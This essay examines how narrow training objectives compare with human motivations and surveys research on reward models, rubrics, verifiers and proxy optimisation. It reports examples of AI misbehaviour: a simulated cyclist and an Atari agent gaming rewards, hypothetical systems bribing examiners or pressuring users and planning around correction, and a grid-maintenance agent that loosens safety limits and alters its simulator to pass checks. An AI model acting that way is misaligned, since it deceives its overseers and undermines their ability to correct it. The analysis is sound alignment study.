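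In *The short-term predictor* (2026), a chapter of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes describes how a few neurons might learn to predict a signal. In his example, a golfer hears "Fore!" and is hit in the face by a ball half a second later. The predictor tracks which inputs tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the signal and strengthens their connections to its output. If the shout comes before eight blows out of ten and is otherwise rare, its connection grows, but the connection for birdsong doesn't, because birdsong is just as common when no ball is coming.

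Byrnes points out that this kind of learning is faster than learning from reward. A reward shows only that something went badly, whereas the blow to the face shows exactly what the predictor should have output half a second earlier. Unlike a fixed reflex, which protects an animal from birth, a predictor can learn to flinch at the low ceiling of a particular cave, even if the cave didn't exist when the animal's ancestors were alive. Some skills can't be learned this way. When a mathematician's proof fails, nothing in her brain or in the world supplies the proof she should have written, so she has to use trial and error.

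In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects the brain to contain hundreds or thousands of these predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. One might predict goosebumps and another might predict tears. Byrnes's most developed example is laughter. He thinks an innate circuit triggers it when there are mild signs of danger but no serious threat, as when a baby is tickled or plays peekaboo. As the child's understanding grows, the predictor for laughter learns subtler mixtures of threat and safety, and eventually the child laughs at an awkward remark over dinner.

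Shame would work similarly. Marblestone told Patel that he would be embarrassed if Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, heard him describe LeCun's theory badly. Evolution could equip Marblestone's brain to respond to rough signs that a person has high status or is displeased, though not to LeCun specifically. His brain could then learn which of its own concepts predict that response.

### How well the evidence fits

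Marblestone called Byrnes's account "very speculative" and wrote in his essay that its details are far from validated. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Byrnes writes that he wants to indicate what kinds of algorithm researchers should look for in the social part, rather than offer complete and accurate descriptions. Marblestone advocates the theory, and he chose the supporting evidence cited below.

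A 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone would expect this, because a learning network can repeat a few kinds of cell many times, while innate circuits need distinct cells that connect to the right partners without learning. But these regions also regulate breathing, body temperature and hormones, so they might need many kinds of cell even if they played no part in training the cortex.

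Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that contribute to social drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified one that makes isolated mice seek company, and David Anderson's at Caltech found another that helps control mating. These results support the claim that some social motives are innate, but they don't show how such a motive becomes attached to an abstract idea.

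Fruit flies come closer to the arrangement that Byrnes proposes. According to Marblestone's essay, they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. This suggests that the fly's brain uses many separate teaching signals.

The songbird evidence is the most informative because the reward depends on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song or further from it. No gene could contain that particular song, so the brain must calculate the reward partly from memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal, and the bird performs the song in its current form. Still, the bird can compare its own sounds directly with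 the remembered song, which is a much simpler basis for reward than a person's sense of disgrace.

Other observations fit Byrnes's theory less well. A reader of his chapter pointed out that newborn opossums climb to their mother's pouch and find a teat after a gestation of only 11 to 13 days. The reader thought this too elaborate for a reflex and too early for learning, and suggested that the learning parts of the brain might start with some behaviour built in. Byrnes replied that following a smell and turning at random when blocked might be enough. He also cited a 1982 study in which infant rats without a cortex appeared to suckle normally, and added that a little built-in behaviour would make no significant difference to his theory. That is reasonable, since the theory requires only that most of the content be learned, but it also means that such findings can hardly test it.

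György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist whom Marblestone mentions as a critic, raises the more basic objection that the concepts of psychology and AI are inventions. He argues that researchers should work out from the brain itself which elements it uses. If he is right, "cost function" may not correspond to anything in the brain. Marblestone answers that some borrowed ideas have worked well. Dopamine neurons, for instance, seem to signal errors in predicting reward much as one reinforcement-learning algorithm requires.

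### Emotion as a forecast of reward

That algorithm depends on a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. In chess, a system that waited for the final result would learn slowly which move had caused a defeat. With a value function, the system can learn after every move from the prediction error:

error = reward received + new estimate − old estimate

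Suppose the system's value estimate is 0.6 before move 15 and 0.2 after its opponent's reply, with no reward in between. The error is 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. This indicates that move 15 was probably a blunder, and the system can learn from it without playing on to move 60.

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that emotions act as a value function for people. He described a man who could no longer feel emotion after brain damage. The man took hours to decide which socks to wear and made bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this to mean that the man could still reason but had lost the quick sense of whether a choice was going well.

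The case is weaker evidence than it sounds. It involves one patient, described from memory, who may not have lost all emotion. A person who felt nothing might not bother with socks at all. The injury may also have damaged his reasoning directly, in which case his bad decisions would be little evidence about the role of emotion. Emotion and reasoning are also hard to separate, since an uneasy hunch that a contract is a bad deal could count as a feeling or as a judgement.

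If emotions act as a value function, as Sutskever suggests, they would make human learning faster without broadening its objectives. A value function predicts rewards that are already defined, so it gives earlier feedback on goals that take years but doesn't add new kinds of reward. In Byrnes's account, one of the Thought Assessors serves as the value function by predicting how rewarding a thought will be overall, while others predict reactions such as tears or a flinch. Marblestone agreed with Sutskever that it was strange for developers to train language models without value functions, but he found it equally strange that the simpler method worked so well.

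### Goals that people invent or adopt

Innate signals, even combined with predictors, don't obviously explain why a woman would decide at 40 to read every book in her village library. A child walking home from school may decide to avoid every crack in the pavement, though nobody rewards him for it. Within seconds he has a goal, a test for success and perhaps a penalty for failure, and if the game is too easy he changes the rules.

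Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers an account of how people get from instincts to goals of this sort. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is using bitterness as a proxy for poison, which lets it avoid the mistake before natural selection eliminates it. Evolution added further proxies, and the later ones tend to be more abstract and to anticipate events further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, while a more recent mechanism lets it imagine the pain and walk around the bush. Heylighen emphasises that these mechanisms never combine into a single score. Each evaluates a different aspect of the situation on its own timescale, and they often conflict.

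Heylighen argues that in people, the disagreement between these mechanisms leads to something like a discussion within the brain. A person imagines various futures, the mechanisms mark each one as attractive or repellent, and she picks one to aim for. Heylighen calls this ability to set one's own goals "autotely". His account would explain why invented goals are so varied, since a person can aim for anything she can imagine if enough of it appeals to her. It also suggests that human preferences may violate Bowling and colleagues' completeness condition, because mechanisms that never produce a common score could easily leave someone unable to rank two options.

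People also take on goals that others have set. A nurse works towards a waiting-time target chosen by a health ministry, and a medieval mason might have spent his life on a cathedral he knew he would never see finished. Institutions can pursue a goal for longer than anyone lives, and they can divide it so that no single member has to want the whole of it. The mason may have cared about his wages, his standing among other masons and the fate of his soul. Byrnes's account gives a plausible explanation. Pay, praise and the threat of disgrace connect the institution's goal to responses its members already have, so they don't need an innate desire for cathedrals.

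### The case that human objectives are just as narrow

If this picture is roughly right, it counts against the contrast between narrow machines and general humans. Each innate signal is extremely narrow. One responds to small dark things that skitter, another to two dots above a line. Next-token prediction is far broader than either. Yet a collection of such signals, combined with a good learner, has produced judges and mathematicians. Silver and colleagues made the same point with their example of a squirrel whose many abilities all served to reduce hunger.

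Much of the remaining breadth comes from culture. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on a kind of bean that is poisonous unless people prepare it in about ten steps, where a mistake in any step can ruin the result. No individual could work out the steps from hunger and stomach aches. People discovered the method over generations of trial and error, and a child can now learn it by watching her elders, even though her innate rewards are no broader than those of her distant ancestors.

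Marblestone conceded that language models have acquired language without eye contact or any of the social rewards that help a child to learn it. He also reported Byrnes's view that a system could become very capable with far fewer innate drives than it would need to have human ethics. On that view, the extra signals in the human brain shape what people care about more than what they can do, and a machine without them might be capable but lack kindness. The evidence from language models is hard to interpret, however, because people with all those drives wrote the text the models learned from, so the models may have benefited indirectly from human rewards.

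People, like trained systems, pursue proxies for their goals. Sweetness is usually a sign of good food, but Heylighen notes that some sweet fruit is poisonous. He sees the same weakness in the measures people invent. Teachers whose schools depend on exam results drill pupils for the exam and neglect understanding. Universities count publications, so researchers split their work into fragmentary papers. A student can cram for a French exam and get the top grade but be unable to order lunch in Paris, because the exam leaves out part of what it is meant to measure.

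The comparison itself is also flawed, because it matches the input of one learning process with the output of another. A training objective shapes what a system learns, whereas a person comes to want a career or a cause after years of learning. A loss should instead be compared with an innate signal such as the flinch, and a person's ambitions with a machine's learned goal, which can be broader or narrower than the objective that produced it.

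### What is left of the contrast

The breadth of human abilities is therefore poor evidence that a system needs a broad objective to become broadly capable. The gap between a training objective and an intended goal still exists, because it doesn't depend on how the brain works. An engineer still wants more from her software than a test suite can measure, even if her concern for its users developed from crude signals about faces and approval.

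Some differences of degree also remain between people and machines. People learn from many signals at once, and these can restrain one another. The student cramming for her exam also gets hungry, bored and lonely, and any of these may pull her away from her books before she neglects everything else for the grade. Heylighen argues that natural selection produced this arrangement by eliminating animals whose instincts systematically misled them. Developers also combine objectives, but only a handful, while Byrnes imagines that people have hundreds or thousands. Nobody has confirmed his number, and having many signals protects people imperfectly, as addiction shows.

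The clearest difference is that people can revise their goals, while a model in training cannot exchange its reward for a better one. A student who has been studying French for grades can decide, after a lunch in Paris, that she cares about speaking it and stop caring about grades. People often fail to use this freedom. Researchers who know that publication counts are a poor measure still split their work into more papers because their jobs depend on the count. But a university can change its rules once enough people have complained, and developers can replace a faulty reward if they notice the fault and can think of a better one that a computer can calculate.

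## Why training objectives stay narrow, and the attempts to widen them

A developer who finds a fault in a reward still needs an affordable replacement. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of an enormous number of attempts. Scores have to be cheap, because she pays for each one, and quick, because the model can't improve until they arrive. They should also be repeatable, giving the same attempt the same score each time, and hard to dispute, so that training doesn't follow one grader's taste. A test suite does well on all four counts, but scores that do so are rarely available for broad goals.

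### What a million scores would cost

Suppose the developer of the bug-repairing model wants to score one million patches. If an automatic test costs $0.001 to run, the whole set costs $1,000. If an expert reads each patch for half an hour at $100 an hour, each score costs $50 and the set costs $50 million. The reading would take 500,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 250 people. If the developer wants to know whether a patch was good for the business that uses the software, she may have to wait a year for the answer, whatever she pays.

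Training happens in rounds, so the wait for an outcome repeats every round. The model makes a batch of attempts, the training procedure adjusts the weights based on the scores, and the adjusted model makes the next batch. A thousand rounds take about 17 hours of testing if each test lasts a minute, but a thousand years if each outcome takes a year. Hiring more people doesn't help, because each round depends on the scores from the one before. A developer training a model to run a business could use records of past businesses instead, but those show how other people's decisions turned out, not how the model's own would.

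These prices are made up, but real projects depend on the same difference. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. Having experts mark those hundred million proofs at $50 each would have cost $5 billion.

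### Which step earned the score

A single score for a long piece of work also carries little information about how the work succeeded. An agent repairing a bug may use thousands of tokens to read twenty files, pursue a wrong theory, drop it, edit five functions and run the program. A pass-or-fail result for the whole attempt provides at most one bit of information. Working out which steps contributed to the result is called the credit assignment problem.

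The usual training formula doesn't separate the steps that helped an attempt from those that didn't. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version that gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If an agent's patch for a bug does better than the rest of its group, training also reinforces the tokens spent on a wrong theory. If the patch does worse, training makes the whole attempt less likely, even if the agent diagnosed the bug correctly and then made a typing error.

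Models learn from this anyway because the mistakes tend to average out. A useless detour appears in both passing and failing attempts, so the credit and blame it receives roughly cancel, while a helpful step appears more often in passing attempts. But this averaging takes many attempts, each of which needs a score, so the difficulty of credit assignment adds to the cost of training when scores are already expensive.

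One remedy is reward shaping, which rewards progress along the way. It speeds up learning, but it can go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a destination. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on each approach and never arriving. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to shape rewards without changing which policies are best. In simple terms, the cyclist loses as much reward for moving away as it gains for approaching, so a full circle earns nothing. Someone still has to define a measure of progress, which is much harder for running a company than for riding a bicycle to a destination.

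### Learning a reward from comparisons

A developer can reduce the amount of human judgement that training needs by collecting a small sample and training a reward model to predict the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established this approach for modern systems, using the video-clip comparisons that Amodei described. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots with non-experts giving feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the system could save effort by requesting feedback only on the cases where its predictions were least certain.

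The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.73. If she chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If she chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction.

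If an expert judged 1 per cent of the million patches at $50 each, the bill would fall from $50 million to $500,000, and the reward model could score the rest for the price of running it, though less accurately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to pick up on superficial features, such as a response's length, its formatting or the quirks of the people who compared the answers. A model in training can then raise its score by writing longer answers, which is an instance of over-optimisation.

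### When the learned reward mixes means with ends

Reward models can also treat a means as an end, a problem that better graders wouldn't remove. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she only wants to be healthy. Her choice is the same in both cases, so a reward model that learns from choices can easily treat eating vegetables as her goal when her goal is health.

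This matters because people judge a situation partly by what they expect to follow from it. In the terms of the previous section, their choices reflect value (the reward still to come) as well as reward. Marklund and colleagues write the resulting mixture, leaving aside changes of scale, as:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

β (beta) is the degree of mixing, from 0 for none to 1 when the learned reward is all value. They then built a very small example to find out how much mixing does harm. It has three states, which one can picture as the work of a builder:

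- Waiting for a planning permit, which earns 0. If the builder applies, the permit arrives with a small probability at each step.
- Digging the foundations, which costs 1. The builder can go on to the next state or keep digging.
- Finishing the house, which earns a large reward. The builder then goes back to waiting.

If a finished house earns 100 and the permit has a 1-in-100 chance of arriving at each step, a builder who always moves on waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step digging and one finishing. This earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, the best possible result. Digging forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

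Foundations have a high value even though digging them costs money. A builder who has reached them has got through the wait, which saves an average of 100 steps worth 0.97 each. Mixing in only 3 per cent of value gives these numbers:

| State | True reward | Value, compared with waiting | Learned reward with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foundations | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Finished house | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

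The learned reward looks almost perfect, since it is still far higher for the finished house than for anything else. But under this reward, a builder who moves on collects about 101.9 every 102 steps, or 1.0 per step, while one who keeps digging collects 1.9 per step. A system that maximises the learned reward will therefore dig forever, which is the worst possible result by the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to this outcome if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough.

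The standard method can provably mix value with the true reward. If people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge each by the value of where it leads, the Bradley-Terry fit recovers only value, so β is 1. Longer clips contain more of the true reward, so they give a partial mixture of the two.

There is some evidence of this outside the proof. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward. It had to climb a ladder to get to a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely because the reward model gave it credit for being about to succeed. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Real therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that earns reward for each short success, and stops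 earning it once the patient recovers, could keep her on one-minute exercises for years.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem on slight mixing covers only their small example and that their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble where the best states are hard to return to and a useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. These conditions fit an agent collecting reward step by step over a long period better than a chatbot that gets one score for a finished answer, since the chatbot's answer ends and it can't collect the same partial reward forever. The problem should therefore grow as developers train systems on longer tasks and reward them along the way to help with credit assignment.

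### Checklists scored by a model

A rubric is a written list of criteria, like the marking scheme for an exam essay. Gunjal and colleagues used one for each question in medicine and science. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each, usually with a good reference answer to work from, and a second model judged whether a response met them. In the simplest version, the reward is:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

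In the rubric, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A verifiable reward is a rubric with only one criterion, such as whether the answer is correct, so a longer rubric can keep that check and score other aspects of the outcome too.

Fixed weights can give the same score to answers of very different quality. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might have two essential criteria and one of each other kind, with a total weight of 3.9. A response that meets every criterion except the essential advice to call an ambulance would score 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. A response that gives that advice and misses only the important and optional criteria would get the same score. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark, which avoids a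 fixed sum but makes the reason for the mark harder to inspect.

Researchers trained a small model and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9 per cent when trained on a judge's mark out of ten, 31.7 per cent when the judge could compare the response with a reference answer, and 35.9 per cent when trained with rubrics based on reference answers. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0 per cent, barely more than the comparison alone, so much of the benefit seems to come from the expertise in the reference answers. A generic checklist, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria specific to each question, so someone has to supply the expertise for each question.

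HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so it may favour a model trained on them. But training with rubrics also improved results on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7 per cent over training on the simple mark, which suggests that the model didn't only learn to satisfy checklists.

A fixed rubric can also stop being useful during training. Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write short stories and rewarded it according to a fixed rubric. Its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. They attribute this partly to the model learning the judge's biases.

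### Verifiers that recognise an answer in other words

Many questions outside mathematics have a correct answer that a simple program can't recognise. If the reference answer is "the demand curve shifts right", a program looking for those words will reject "people want more of it at every price". *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found the problem even in school mathematics, where rules could check only 60.3 per cent of the answers in its exam data. Across many subjects, the figure was 45.4 per cent.

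They replaced the rule with a generative verifier, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and judges whether the two answers match. The reward can be its yes-or-no verdict or the probability it gives to "yes". Using the probability gives a doubtful match a smaller reward than a clear one.

Su and colleagues tested this on school mathematics and on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education. As they increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the college questions fell from 26.2 to 16.9 per cent under the rule but rose from 30.8 to 35.0 per cent under the verifier. The rule looked for the reference answer inside the response, so the model probably learned to produce wording that the rule accepted. In their 2026 conference version,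 they report that their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a general model ten times its size by 8.6 per cent, and that the gains carried over to seven other benchmarks.

The comparison with the larger model slightly overstates the method's benefit, because only the small model had trained on this kind of question. In the 2025 experiments, the same model graded the final tests and supplied the verdicts used to train the verifier, so the small model may have partly learned what that grader accepts. However, the grader's verdicts closely matched those of a different company's model, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

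A verifier of this kind lets an objective cover more situations, but it still scores only whether the final answer is right, and it needs a reference answer to compare against. *RLPR* (2025) removes the verifier and uses as the reward the probability that the model in training assigns to the reference answer. This needs fewer resources but still requires a reference answer. Neither method helps with a goal like "run this company well", because nobody has a reference answer for it.

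### Rewards from measured effects

Reward models, rubrics and verifiers all judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement when a person does it, and they think it limits what a system can learn. An expert reading cake recipes may mark down an unusual one that would have made a wonderful cake, and a system trained on her marks will then never discover it. Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which measure the results of acting on an answer. For example, somebody could bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was good. Other signals could include heart rate, exam results, profit, the strength of a new material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

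No single signal would serve every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit a person's goal. For a user who wants to "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. If she reports exhaustion, it could give less weight to steps. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, in which the system maximises the measured signals and adjusts which signals count according to the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a great deal of learning. The proposal would widen objectives in two ways that the other methods mostly do not, by letting the score come later and letting the user revise it.

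Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but thinks the rewards would lead to disaster. A capable system that maximises steps on a fitness tracker could take the tracker from its owner and fix it to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise. A system rewarded for her Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding her satisfaction to the reward would give the system a reason to pressure her into saying she is satisfied. He describes the two-level design as a second learning system that sets the weights on a hundred measured signals, and argues that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every combination is dangerous.

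Silver and Sutton partly anticipated this. They argue that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error, much as managers change a target when staff start gaming it, though they don't guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes accepts that this works today, when developers can switch off a misbehaving system, change its reward and try again. He expects it to stop working once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but give up the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

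Byrnes's more extreme examples assume a system that can outwit its owners, and he supports his conclusion with examples rather than a proof. He also says that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread the two-level design. But his point about the tracker doesn't depend on a superhuman system. Steps are a proxy for fitness whether a person or a sensor counts them, and an effect measured in the world may still not be the one people wanted.

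Grounded rewards can also be expensive and slow to collect. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs lengthy trials. They suggest that a system could learn to predict the effects of its actions and use those predictions to plan, which would reduce the number of real trials. But the predictions can be wrong in the unusual cases where real experience is most useful.

### Whether a wider objective must be less exact

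Developers can sometimes widen an objective without making it less exact. They can add a speed requirement and a security scan to a test suite, and a computer can check both as reliably as it checks the original tests. A rule that looks for particular words gives consistent verdicts, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Replacing that rule with a model's judgement, as the generative verifier did, made the reward broader and more accurate. This was possible because experts had already settled what the right answers were.

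Motwani and colleagues have one of the more promising results of 2026 in creative writing, which has no right answers. Their method relies on judging a story often being easier than writing one. When their base model wrote several stories and picked the best by comparing them in pairs, an outside judge usually preferred its pick to a single attempt. They therefore used a frozen copy of the model as the judge during training, and a story's reward was the share of the other stories it beat. They also changed the objective during training, starting the judge with one criterion and adding another every 100 steps. The newest criterion got half the weight and the older ones split the other half equally, so with four criteria the weights were 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

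Training with changing criteria kept the model improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas training with a fixed rubric levelled off after a few hundred. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. The same method raised scores on HealthBench by 14.6 per cent over the original model. Changing the criteria makes it harder for the model to exploit any one of them, and comparisons give a useful signal even when nobody could say what mark out of ten a story deserves.

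The method only partly escapes the trade-off. The human test compared the trained model with its starting point, which is a low bar for a small model, and readers can still disagree about a story in a way they can't about a failed test. The criteria came from a list the researchers prepared in advance, so the method doesn't reproduce how a writer discovers halfway through a novel what she wants it to be. Comparing every pair of stories also takes more judgements than giving each story a single mark. Eight stories make 28 pairs, which means 112 judgements with four criteria.

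Developers can also combine exact and broad rewards. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes using automatic verifiers for tasks with checkable answers and, for the rest, a judge model that compares responses with a fixed reference. Another model checks the judge's reasoning and lowers the judge's training reward when the judge reaches the right preference for a bad reason. Adding this check improved results on every benchmark by 0.5 to 3 per cent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards with rubrics outperformed using either alone.

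The delay before a score arrives is much harder to shorten. A developer who wants to train on how a business turns out has to wait for the result or use a forecast, which is another proxy.

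## What happens to the parts of a goal that the objective leaves out

The parts of a goal that a proxy leaves out get worse when they compete with the rewarded parts for something scarce, such as time, money or attention. Without that competition, a developer may hope that they will stay roughly as they were. A reward for passing tests, for example, favors neither readable nor unreadable code.

Suppose an online shop has 10 staff to divide between sales and repairs. With *a* people in sales and *b* in repairs, the result is worth ln *a* + ln *b* to the owner. The logarithms give diminishing returns, so going from one salesperson to two adds as much value as going from four to eight. A system assigns the staff and can split a person's week between the two jobs, but it is rewarded only for *a*.

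| Staff on sales (a) | Staff on repairs (b) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

The proxy works well at first, because a shop with one salesperson needs more. Past the even split, the reward keeps rising while the value falls faster and faster. With 9 people on sales, moving a little more time to sales loses nine times as much value as it gains, and with 9.9 it loses 99 times as much. An owner who checked only the early results would have concluded that the reward was good.

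### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this happens under fairly general conditions. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. A shared constraint limits the attributes, so once the world reaches that limit, increasing one means decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a fixed proxy that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

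"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a robot optimizes a proxy objective and the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does include. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

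That need not be a disaster, since the floor may be acceptable. But their main theorem shows that if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising the proxy will eventually bring the person down to any given level of value, however low, or below it. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for every level of value, the possible states at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like the shop's are enough to meet this condition, given some technical assumptions.

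The shop also shows which assumptions carry the result:

- **The floor is low.** If a contract kept at least four people on repairs, the system would stop at six and four. That split is worth 3.18, almost the best possible.
- **The attributes cannot fully replace each other.** If the value were a + b, every split would be worth 10 and the incomplete reward would do no harm.
- **They compete.** If repairs drew on a separate team, rewarding sales would leave them alone.
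- **The system optimises to the end, and nobody changes its reward.** An owner who stopped it at five and five would have the best possible shop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero. A system that raises revenue and engagement evenly first lifts the total from 16 to 20, when all four equal 5. It then continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and diversity and well-being reach zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. In their own simulation, the total eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes the objective included.

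Economists know a similar problem from contracts, which cannot specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with contract designers, because both must turn an intended goal into something that can guide behaviour.

One remedy is to make the robot hold everything the proxy omits at its current level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the developer has to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can steadily improve outcomes by repeatedly rewarding the attributes that matter most at the moment. In the shop, that means whichever job has fewer people. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't obstruct changes to its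 reward. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it could sacrifice a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue.

The theorem therefore gives a precise reason to value the freedom to revise goals, which people have and a model in training lacks. It doesn't show how often real objectives meet its conditions. Many desirable qualities improve together; clearer code, for example, is also easier to get right. Developers also usually stop training long before reaching a limit.

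### Why a more capable system can do worse

How far a system gets on a fixed objective depends partly on its ability. A less capable system might never put more than six of the shop's people on sales, while a more capable one reaches 9.99. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain before a very capable agent can pursue it safely. Their result applies to objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them, so it excludes imitation, which scores the actions themselves.

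Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing an agent's performance with two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or the designer's wishes. It is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. The second is an extremely capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective, which is far more dangerous because it rearranges the world to suit a goal unrelated to anyone's wishes. They place a safety threshold between the two results and call any performance below it catastrophic.

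Their theorem sets a minimum on the information that a safe objective must contain:

bits of information ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If s is the safety threshold and q is a measure of how well an agent does under an arbitrary objective, then:

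D = s × log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))

Dividing by attainability accounts for the fact that the designer sets the objective before the agent finds out what is possible. Identifying one safe outcome is little use if the agent can't reach it. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the objective has to identify about a million safe ones for the agent to be likely to find one it can reach.

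With a threshold of 0.5 and q at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. An attainability of one in a million gives a minimum of 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure is far larger. They consider an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and test logs. Specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

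That estimate is the weakest part of the argument. The theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, but people generalise constantly, and someone who objects to one blackout will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that a group may be as hard to reach as a single outcome. Their argument assumes that an agent that can reach one outcome in a group can reach them all. But "the lights stayed on all year" covers an enormous number of outcomes, and an agent that can't produce one of them can often produce another. How much information a safe objective needs depends on how far people's judgements generalise from one outcome to others, which nobody has measured.

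The account of capability is more convincing. In another example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for keeping outages rare and passing periodic simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An agent acting at random would struggle to get even one change accepted. A designer who had seen both tricks could forbid them, but she would have to anticipate the others.

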